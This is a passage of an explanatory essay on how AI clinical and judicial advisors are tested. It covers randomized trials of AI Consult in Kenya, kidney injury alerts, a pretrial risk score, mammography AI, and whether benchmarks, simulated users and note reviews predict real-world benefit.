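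Randomizing by clinician avoids much of this, because each clinician either has the advisor or doesn't. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, chose this design for the trial of AI Consult. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the trial needs more of them, by a factor equal to the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

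Here m is the number of cases in a cluster, such as one clinician's patients. The intracluster correlation, r, measures how alike those cases are, from 0 (no more alike than any other cases) to 1 (identical). Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an r of about 0.006. The table shows how much information the 9,347 patients analysed in the trial would provide under each design if r stayed the same.

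| Chance assigns the advisor to | Patients per cluster | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient | 1 | 1.0 | 9,347 |
| Each of 103 clinicians | 91 | 1.5 | 6,200 |
| Each of 16 clinics | 584 | 4.3 | 2,200 |

A small error in r greatly changes the effective sample size. If r were 0.02, the design effect for clinicians would be 2.8, and the trial would have been equivalent to one with only about 3,400 independent patients.

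Randomizing whole sites protects best against contamination, since colleagues who talk to each other all have the same tools. But it yields the least information for a given number of patients, and with only a few sites, chance may put the sickest patients in one group. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the advisor, in random order. Hospitals often find this easier to accept, but the researchers have to separate the advisor's effect from anything else that changed over the same months.

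### AI Consult and the first study

Penda gave the rebuilt AI Consult to half of its clinicians in early 2025. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, and independent physicians looked for errors in a sample of the notes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

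Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients whose clinician didn't have the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of patients whose clinician did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the errors can't have made much difference to how patients felt soon afterwards, so preventing some of them could hardly have a large effect on that measure.

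The authors worked at Penda and at OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used. They openly acknowledged the lack of a clear effect on patients. An independent test was already under way.

### The randomized trial

Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They had randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, and death. Two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

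The panel also rated the notes of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This is good evidence of better notes but weaker evidence of better care, because the software let clinicians copy parts of the model's text into the record. Measures closer to what clinicians did showed little change. Clinicians with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever, start treatment for newly found high blood pressure, or refer malnourished children. Antibiotic costs fell by about $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04, though the model's figure leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

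| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 | 17 |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% cut to an 8% rise.

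The reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital stays to AI Consult. By the rule of three, with the design effect of 1.5, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or roughly one patient a day at Penda's volume. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference does not prove equal safety.

Contamination may have hidden part of any benefit in the trial, because it drew on the same workforce as the first study and some clinicians in its comparison group had probably already learned from AI Consult. In the first study, the share of visits in which AI Consult began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, which suggests that they were learning from it.

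### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

In the raw counts, more patients had treatment failures with AI Consult than without it. The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* is the adjusted figure.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it probably happened because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one clinic, Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

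| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B (healthier patients) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The advisor prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic but looks harmful when the clinics' results are combined (Simpson's paradox), because most of the patients who get its advice attend the clinic where failures are common.

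The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment deserves more doubt than one visible in the raw counts, and here even the adjusted interval includes the possibility of no effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this agreement is partly a result of the statistical model, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them. Randomizing clinicians separately within each clinic would probably have kept the groups better balanced.

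### What clinicians did with red alerts

Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they could ignore the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts.

| | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| **Panel's view of the advice** | |
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| **What the clinician did** | |
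| Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel judged the clinician's choice to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The staff were not automatically accepting the model's advice, so automation bias doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The panel had more time and no patients waiting, and may have underrated practical reasons for departing from the advice, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. Still, an advisor whose warnings are right nine times out of ten will help much less than its accuracy suggests if people act fully on only a fifth of them.

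### Why a modest benefit takes more than 100,000 patients

Suppose the rate of bad outcomes is p₁ without the advisor and p₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a trial needs roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so a benefit half as large takes about four times as many patients. The table applies this to both groups together, with the Kenyan trial's design effect of 1.5 and an allowance for losing touch with 10% of patients.

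| Benefit to detect | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of treatment failures prevented | 2% | 1% | 7,700 |
| A quarter of treatment failures prevented | 2% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| A tenth of treatment failures prevented | 2% | 1.8% | 244,000 |
| A quarter of deaths and hospital stays prevented | 0.4% | 0.3% | 183,000 |

Agweyu and colleagues had planned for the scenario in the first row, with a slightly more cautious target of 9,000 patients. Very few treatments halve the rate of an outcome, so the trial was likely to miss a realistic benefit. The team commissioned simulations, which suggested that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Enrolling them at the original trial's pace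 would take more than three years, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Trials of this size are possible when they fit into routine care. For example, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography included about 106,000 women.

Researchers could also test the advisor on patients with more at stake. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another author, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. A hospital ward has more bad outcomes to prevent, so a trial there can be smaller, but its result may not apply to a clinic.

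A 14-day outcome also misses some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult suggested checking the boy's heart because it was beating fast. Njeri heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. If Njeri had sent the boy home and his cold had cleared up, the trial might well have counted the visit as a success.

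### Kidney alerts and an unexpected rise in deaths

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients, and staff often miss it because it has no symptoms of its own. A computer can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that blood tests routinely measure. Many US hospitals and Britain's National Health Service therefore introduced automatic alerts before anyone had good evidence that they helped. The alerts use a fixed rule instead of machine learning, but staff have to decide how to respond, as they would with a sepsis model.

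Wilson and colleagues tested such an alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. They randomized by patient because seven different clinicians typically saw each patient's record. For half of the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician opened the record. For the rest, the software logged the alert without showing it.

Over 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 20.9% of patients without alerts. Staff noticed the alerts but changed their care only slightly. For example, they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without.

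At the two hospitals without teaching programmes, 59 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of those without (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without. Two years before the trial, the death rate among such patients at the two non-teaching hospitals had also been 8.6%, so the comparison group's death rate wasn't unusually low.

Wilson and colleagues found no mechanism for the deaths. Extra fluids, drug exposure and the number of other alerts didn't explain them. They suggest that alerts may have distracted staff from more important work, or led them to act when nothing was needed. They had planned from early on to compare hospitals, but chose the split between teaching and non-teaching hospitals after seeing the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the relative risk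 of death from 1.82 to 1.58. They call the finding a hypothesis, which seems right, though a hospital that resembles those two should take it seriously.

An ethics board let the trial go ahead without patients' consent because everyone assumed an alert carried minimal risk. The formal interim analysis didn't break results down by hospital, so it could not have revealed the problem. A board that monitors an advisor at several sites should review each site's results separately, even if the numbers are small.

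Later studies did not support these alerts much more strongly. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested a more specific alert that named drugs that might be harming the kidneys. Among 5,060 patients, clinicians stopped more of those drugs, but the main outcome did not improve significantly. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no fewer deaths with alerts, although kidney injury was less likely to get worse.

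Kidney alerts seem to have looked much better in studies without randomization than in randomized trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier studies without randomization, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomized trials were less favourable, and in the paper's own trial of 2,208 adults, the alert changed care without improving outcomes. Studies without randomization often compare patients before and after a hospital introduces an alert, so the measured effect of the alert includes the effect of anything else that improved in the meantime.

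### A risk score for judges

The Public Safety Assessment is a points formula that predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. It uses the person's age and about eight facts about charges and criminal history. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release on a signed promise to return or release only after a cash payment. Dozens of US jurisdictions use the assessment.

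Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the score from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how cases were randomized. A clerk numbered them in the order they arrived, and the judge got the score only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors couldn't manipulate this because only the clerk knew which number was next. In an early analysis of 1,891 cases, judges let people leave on a signed promise in 705 cases with the score and 705 without it.

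In the full data, the score did change judges' decisions. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% could leave on a signed promise when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But across the two full groups, there was no significant difference in arrests for a new crime (28% with scores, 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

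Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The score did poorly at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and bail had little influence on what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay. For the other 95%, the choice of bail made no difference to the outcome, so no score could have helped by guiding that choice.

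Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly in *Triage Score* that a judge needs to know how much an intervention would change the outcome, whereas a risk score predicts what will happen without one. Someone at high risk may commit a crime with or without bail, and bail may make a crime more likely for some people.

Judges' accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what people held on cash bail would have done if released on a promise. Randomization solves part of this problem. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, both groups contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released on a promise. If judges with the score release ten fewer such people per 1,000, they must be requiring cash from ten more. The same reasoning works for people who wouldn't reoffend, so researchers can calculate the change in both kinds of mistake without knowing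 the total number of either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to interim data and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy when they had the score. Following the score automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who wouldn't have reoffended.

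The effect also depends on who is deciding. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the 2020 analysis covered a single judge, and uses simulated judges to study how individual habits affect such estimates. In Dane County, the score was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed. In a sister trial of the same formula in Utah, which Imai and colleagues analyse, the score was usually more lenient. In about half of all cases, Utah's judges required cash bail despite a recommendation to release the person without it. They released people without cash bail in 23.6% of cases when they saw the score and 18.3% when they didn't. The Utah trial randomized by defendant, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group.

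Dane County ended randomization before the results were out. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from December 2019, announced that judges would get the score in every eligible case involving someone in custody from January 2020. The summary of the final report came out four years later.

### What AI trials usually measure

Most published AI trials report better results than these. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023, and 70 of them (81%) reported a favourable main result. The review left out trials of simple points formulas like the one in Wisconsin.

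| Main outcome | Trials | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance, such as growths found | 46 | 35 |
| Management of care, such as time with blood glucose in range | 18 | 17 |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 |
| Clinicians' decisions | 7 | 6 |

More than half of the trials measured how well clinicians detected something, and few measured whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. Thirty-seven were in gastroenterology, usually testing whether AI helped doctors find growths during an endoscopy. Four research groups or companies ran 24 of those 37 trials. Nearly two-thirds of all the trials took place at a single centre. The median trial had 359 patients, which is enough to detect a change in a common event like finding a growth. A trial that small could detect an effect on deaths only if the advisor cut a death rate of 20% roughly in half.

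Han and colleagues suspect that some unfavourable trials were never published, so the true success rate is probably below 81%. The review's figures on time are less favourable to AI but perhaps more reliable, since a longer procedure is no reason to withhold a paper. Of the 52 trials that measured how long the work took, AI saved time in 18, added time in 13 and made no significant difference in 21.

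### Is the model obsolete before its trial reports?

Many developers argue that randomized trials are too slow for AI. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released stronger models by the time the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues accept the point and describe their results as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

The objection is weaker for advisors that change slowly. Hospitals ran kidney alerts for years on a fixed rule, and every jurisdiction that uses the Public Safety Assessment uses the same scores. Even in Kenya, most of the delay came after the trial. Enrolment took 12 weeks, and the journal accepted the paper 46 weeks later. The researchers could have shortened that wait considerably by publishing the main result as soon as they had it.

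Software can also speed up enrolment. In the kidney trial, when a clinician opened a patient's chart, the record system automatically checked whether the patient was eligible and randomized those who were. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other trials of alerts could do the same. Automatic enrolment removes much of the cost of a large trial, but researchers still have to wait for outcomes and decide when patients should give consent.

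In a platform trial, new versions of an advisor can join and old ones can leave while the trial continues. Versions tested at the same time share a comparison group, so testing three takes four groups of patients instead of the six that separate trials would need. Researchers used this design to test COVID-19 treatments quickly. It saves less when versions arrive one after another, because each must be compared with patients treated in the same period. It also doesn't help much when a single comparison takes 139,000 patients and a new model comes out every few months.

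The remaining possibility is to approve a procedure for updates instead of each new version. A developer and a regulator would agree beforehand on what may change, which tests a new version must pass and when it needs another trial. This would suit AI Consult, which is designed so that Penda can easily switch models. But the procedure is only as good as its tests. GPT-4o would have passed a test that required only better clinicians' notes, and nobody yet knows whether it helped patients.

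Some of a trial's findings also remain useful after the model is replaced. The panel judged 4.2% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate, but that figure is of little use for predicting how the next version will perform. The rate of treatment failure without AI, about 2%, describes the clinics and not the model. Even a perfect advisor that everyone obeyed could therefore have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients within 14 days. The harm from a faulty update has no such limit, so Penda would have more reason to repeat the safety checks with each new model than to repeat the search for a benefit.

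## Which tiers have predicted what happened in use

A trial of 139,000 patients is impractical for most AI advisors, so people deciding whether to use an advisor usually rely on cheaper tests. Whether that is reasonable depends on the tests' predictive validity, which is how well their results forecast what happens in real use.

### What would count as proof

A direct study of predictive validity would score a few dozen advisors at two tiers, put them all into use and record what happened to patients. It would show whether the advisors that did best in the tests also did best in use, and whether the tests correctly predicted the size of the benefit. A test can get the order right but the size wrong. For example, a benchmark that overstated every chatbot's accuracy by 40 points could still rank the chatbots correctly. That ranking would help a hospital choose between two products, but not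 decide whether to buy either.

Nobody seems to have published a study of which tiers of evidence predicted what happened in use. Yu and colleagues' review covers 86 radiology algorithms, but it compares retrospective with external validation, neither of which is real use. The hydronephrosis model and Google's mammography software went from a retrospective test to a silent run, in which no doctor acted on their output.

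A handful of advisors would be too few to show how well a test predicts results in use. If test scores and results in use had a correlation of 0.5 across ten advisors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the test could predict results very well or not at all. With 30 advisors, the interval would still run from 0.17 to 0.73.

The evidence is also limited because hospitals don't switch on a model that fails its silent run, such as one that flags every kidney. Only models that pass reach patients, so even a silent run that was very good at catching broken models might show no correlation with later success. For now, the evidence comes from partial comparisons, mostly of one product or one group of patients at a time.

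### Exam questions, simulated users and real people

The chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues is the most direct comparison between low-cost tests and results from real users. The chatbots did far better alone than the people using them. The researchers also checked whether two other common tests would have predicted the users' poor results.

One was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers picked out 236 questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results, scenario by scenario. The exam score was higher than the users' score in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for naming a condition, and in 26 of 30 for choosing a course of action. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so the exam did little to predict where users would do relatively well. In several combinations,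 the model scored above 80% on the exam and its users scored below 20%.

For the other test, a language model played the patient in 300 conversations.

| | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 57.3% | less than 44.2% |

The simulated users were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Where simulated users scored ten points higher on this measure, real users scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated users' scores had no relationship to real users' scores. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares simulated and real conversations on the same tasks, also finds that simulated users miss some behaviour specific to a subject area.

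An exam question supplies the facts and asks for a single answer. In conversation, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, and the user had to choose among them. Only 34% of the suggested conditions were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final answers, so users chose only slightly better than chance. Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that does well alone. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76% with its help and 74% without it.

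The Oxford correlations compare results across medical scenarios. A buyer wants to know which chatbot is better, and three chatbots are too few to show whether exams predict that. Llama 3 named relevant conditions most often when working alone, Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed the most in their final answers, but some of those differences are small enough to be due to chance. The slopes are also uncertain because each is based on only ten scenarios. For naming conditions with Command R+, the estimated slope was −0.01, give or take 0.51.

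The participants were also imagining their symptoms, so the experiment was itself a simulation, though with real people. Someone in pain might describe the problem more carefully or stop reading after the first paragraph.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, though several studies from 2026 cover parts of it.

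The largest study is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini model. One chatbot simply answered whatever the user wrote, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The interviewing chatbots were about 28% more accurate on average, where a chatbot was counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one a clinician gave the user.

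This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of the information that users leave out. It doesn't show whether users understood the list or chose better care because of it, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot. The accuracy figures also cover only the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis, and clinicians examined 517 of those cases in detail. In those 517 cases, the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

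Chatbots don't reliably conduct such an interview unless someone tells them to. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested three recent models for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, using four scripted cases that began with a vague message. One opened with a misspelled complaint about vomiting and possible food poisoning. The patient later turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose, a combination that can be fatal. None of the models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply.

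| | No instruction | Told to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan once the patient mentioned it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for the patient to give a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than its content. Even with it, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines at the start. The 12 results come from running four cases once on each model, so they don't estimate how often models fail to ask. They do show that a score on complete written cases would miss this failure, because those cases already mention the patient's diabetes.

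An unrealistic test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeats an earlier study in which a health chatbot underestimated the urgency of many emergencies. It compares exam-style prompts with messages written as a patient would write them, and finds that the format affects how often newer models appear to fail.

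Repeating the study by Bean and colleagues would be cheap. They paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in eight weeks. A developer could run the same scenarios with a control group and a current model instructed to ask questions first.

### The note and the patient

Trained health workers should be better than the public at telling an AI advisor what matters. But researchers often judge the result by asking experts to read the workers' notes, which contain only what the workers noticed and chose to record. The first AI Consult study in Kenya relied on this kind of review.

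*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other measures for 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

1. A community health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan covering diagnosis, tests and treatment.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it.
3. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment, so neither of the worker's plans affected anyone's care.
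4. The researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. Once the results were in, the physician rated both of the worker's plans without knowing which one the AI had influenced.

After seeing the AI's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they reported after 95% of visits that the AI had helped them provide better care. The physicians saw almost no difference, finding at least one error in about 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans with missing medicines fell from about 38% to 36%, while tests of no clinical use rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

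Academic physicians who had not met the patients then reviewed the notes for 59 of them.

| Same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of plans with an error | −16 points | −4 points (not significant) |
| AI-assisted plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |

The reviewers preferred the AI-assisted plans by about 25 points, while the examining physicians leaned towards the originals by about 7. If we treat the two sets of ratings as independent, the gap of 33 points has a standard error of roughly 14, so it is probably not due to chance. But the researchers chose these patients because the examining physician rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different, so the size of the gap may not hold for ordinary patients.

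It is also unclear which doctors were right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the AI encouraged the workers to treat. The reviewers had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better, but the examining physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the tablets.

The laboratory results support the physicians' view of the other conditions, although the physicians had already seen these results when they rated the plans. Revised plans included 27 more anaemia tests, of which one (3.7%) was positive, compared with about 11% when the researchers tested nearly everyone with symptoms. The share of patients whose treatment didn't match their test results hardly changed. But no laboratory test could settle the dispute about blood pressure, and the study took place in the dry season,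 when malaria is rare.

Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify the AI's suggestions, which averaged 3.8 per patient. About 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plans closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful advice.

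The Kenyan results were similar. Reviewers gave higher ratings to notes by clinicians who had AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in treatment failure. These two programmes are the main evidence that experts who read notes overestimate an advisor's benefit, though neither shows that the benefit was zero.

Satisfaction is an even worse guide, given how much the Nigerian workers liked advice that barely improved their plans. Some newer studies still rely on it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google offered to 5,960 US adults through its health app. People who used an AI designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment felt better prepared than those who used an ordinary chatbot, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. It is unknown whether their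 appointments went any better.

### Two generations of mammography software

Breast screening has the longest record, because two generations of software have gone from tests on old scans to routine use. The first was computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved the first CAD system, the ImageChecker M1000, in 1998. *Expanding Horizons* explains that the system digitized X-ray film, then used one algorithm to look for groups of at least three bright spots and another to look for masses with lines radiating from them. Its developers had trained it on only several hundred cases.

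In reader studies, a form of retrospective validation, radiologists read a collection of past scans, which researchers usually select to include far more cancers than a clinic would see. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that commercial CAD systems consistently had higher sensitivity than radiologists in such studies.

Higher Medicare payments, rather than evidence, seem to have made CAD common. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* reports that fewer than 5% of users adopted it at first, and that use rose sharply once Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid more for scans read with it. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that by 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and that it cost more than $400 million a year.

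Studies of routine use were much less favourable. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes two. In one, from 1998 to 2002, radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. In the other, published in 2011, they recalled more women with CAD but didn't find a larger share of cancers. The largest comparison, which covered 323,973 women and 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, found no benefit and some loss of sensitivity, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*.

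False marks probably explain much of this. CAD systems produced one to two per case, so even a system that marked every cancer would also make 1,000 to 2,000 false marks on 1,000 scans.

| | Cancers in 1,000 scans | False marks for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched reader study | 500 | 2 to 4 |
| Ordinary screening | 5 | 200 to 400 |

A radiologist in the reader study has good reason to look closely at each mark. In a clinic, where disease is rarer, the same radiologist soon learns that nearly all the marks are wrong. Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can remain accurate when prevalence changes, even though the radiologist responds to the marks differently.

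A large British trial found that a single radiologist with CAD performed about as well as two radiologists without it, which suggests that CAD can help. But a US hospital could not have relied on that result, because US clinics added CAD to a single reader instead of using it to replace a second one, and they had different financial incentives. The US studies were not randomized, though, so clinics with and without CAD may have differed in other ways.

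Modern AI also did well in reader studies. In one that *ESR Essentials* describes, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% with AI and their specificity from 77% to 79%. A buyer could not have used that result to judge whether the new software would help in practice, because the old software had also produced favourable reader studies and then did not help in practice.

The Swedish MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results for 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Women were randomly assigned either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

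| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is about 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80%. The AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

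The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, not from preventing interval cancers. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at the next screening or later, or never. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms leads to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is probably real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some harmless cancers would look the same. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

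Researchers have also tested the software used in this trial, Transpara version 1.7, on past scans. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, it gave its highest risk score to 45.0% of the interval cancers. In the trial, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range excludes the 45% reduction that would be expected if the software prevented every interval cancer to which it gave its highest score.

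The two figures measure different things, since a high score only helps if a radiologist then spots the cancer and recalls the woman. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues used a stricter method on the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers. They checked whether the AI had marked the right place, and two radiologists judged whether any sign of cancer was visible. That gives a more realistic upper limit, though it still assumes the radiologist would have acted on the mark.

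The European panel cites two non-randomized studies in which AI-supported reading raised cancer detection by 17% and 18%, compared with 29% in the randomized MASAI trial. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how Germany has begun to collect results from routine screening. So far, modern mammography AI is the best example of an advisor whose good test results have carried over to clinics, at least for finding cancers.

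### Do tested devices have fewer recalls?

Official recall records cover many more products, but they are a crude measure of safety. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 FDA-authorized AI devices with the agency's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorization. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

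Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was among the most important causes of the recalls, but the data don't support so firm a conclusion.

A recall shows that someone found a fault and the company acted on it, whether or not the fault harmed a patient. A harmful device that few hospitals use, or that nobody monitors, may never be recalled. Some of the 182 recalls, such as the 27 for physical or biochemical hazards, had causes that testing the AI could not have revealed. A company may also have tested its device without reporting the test in the public summary that the researchers relied on.

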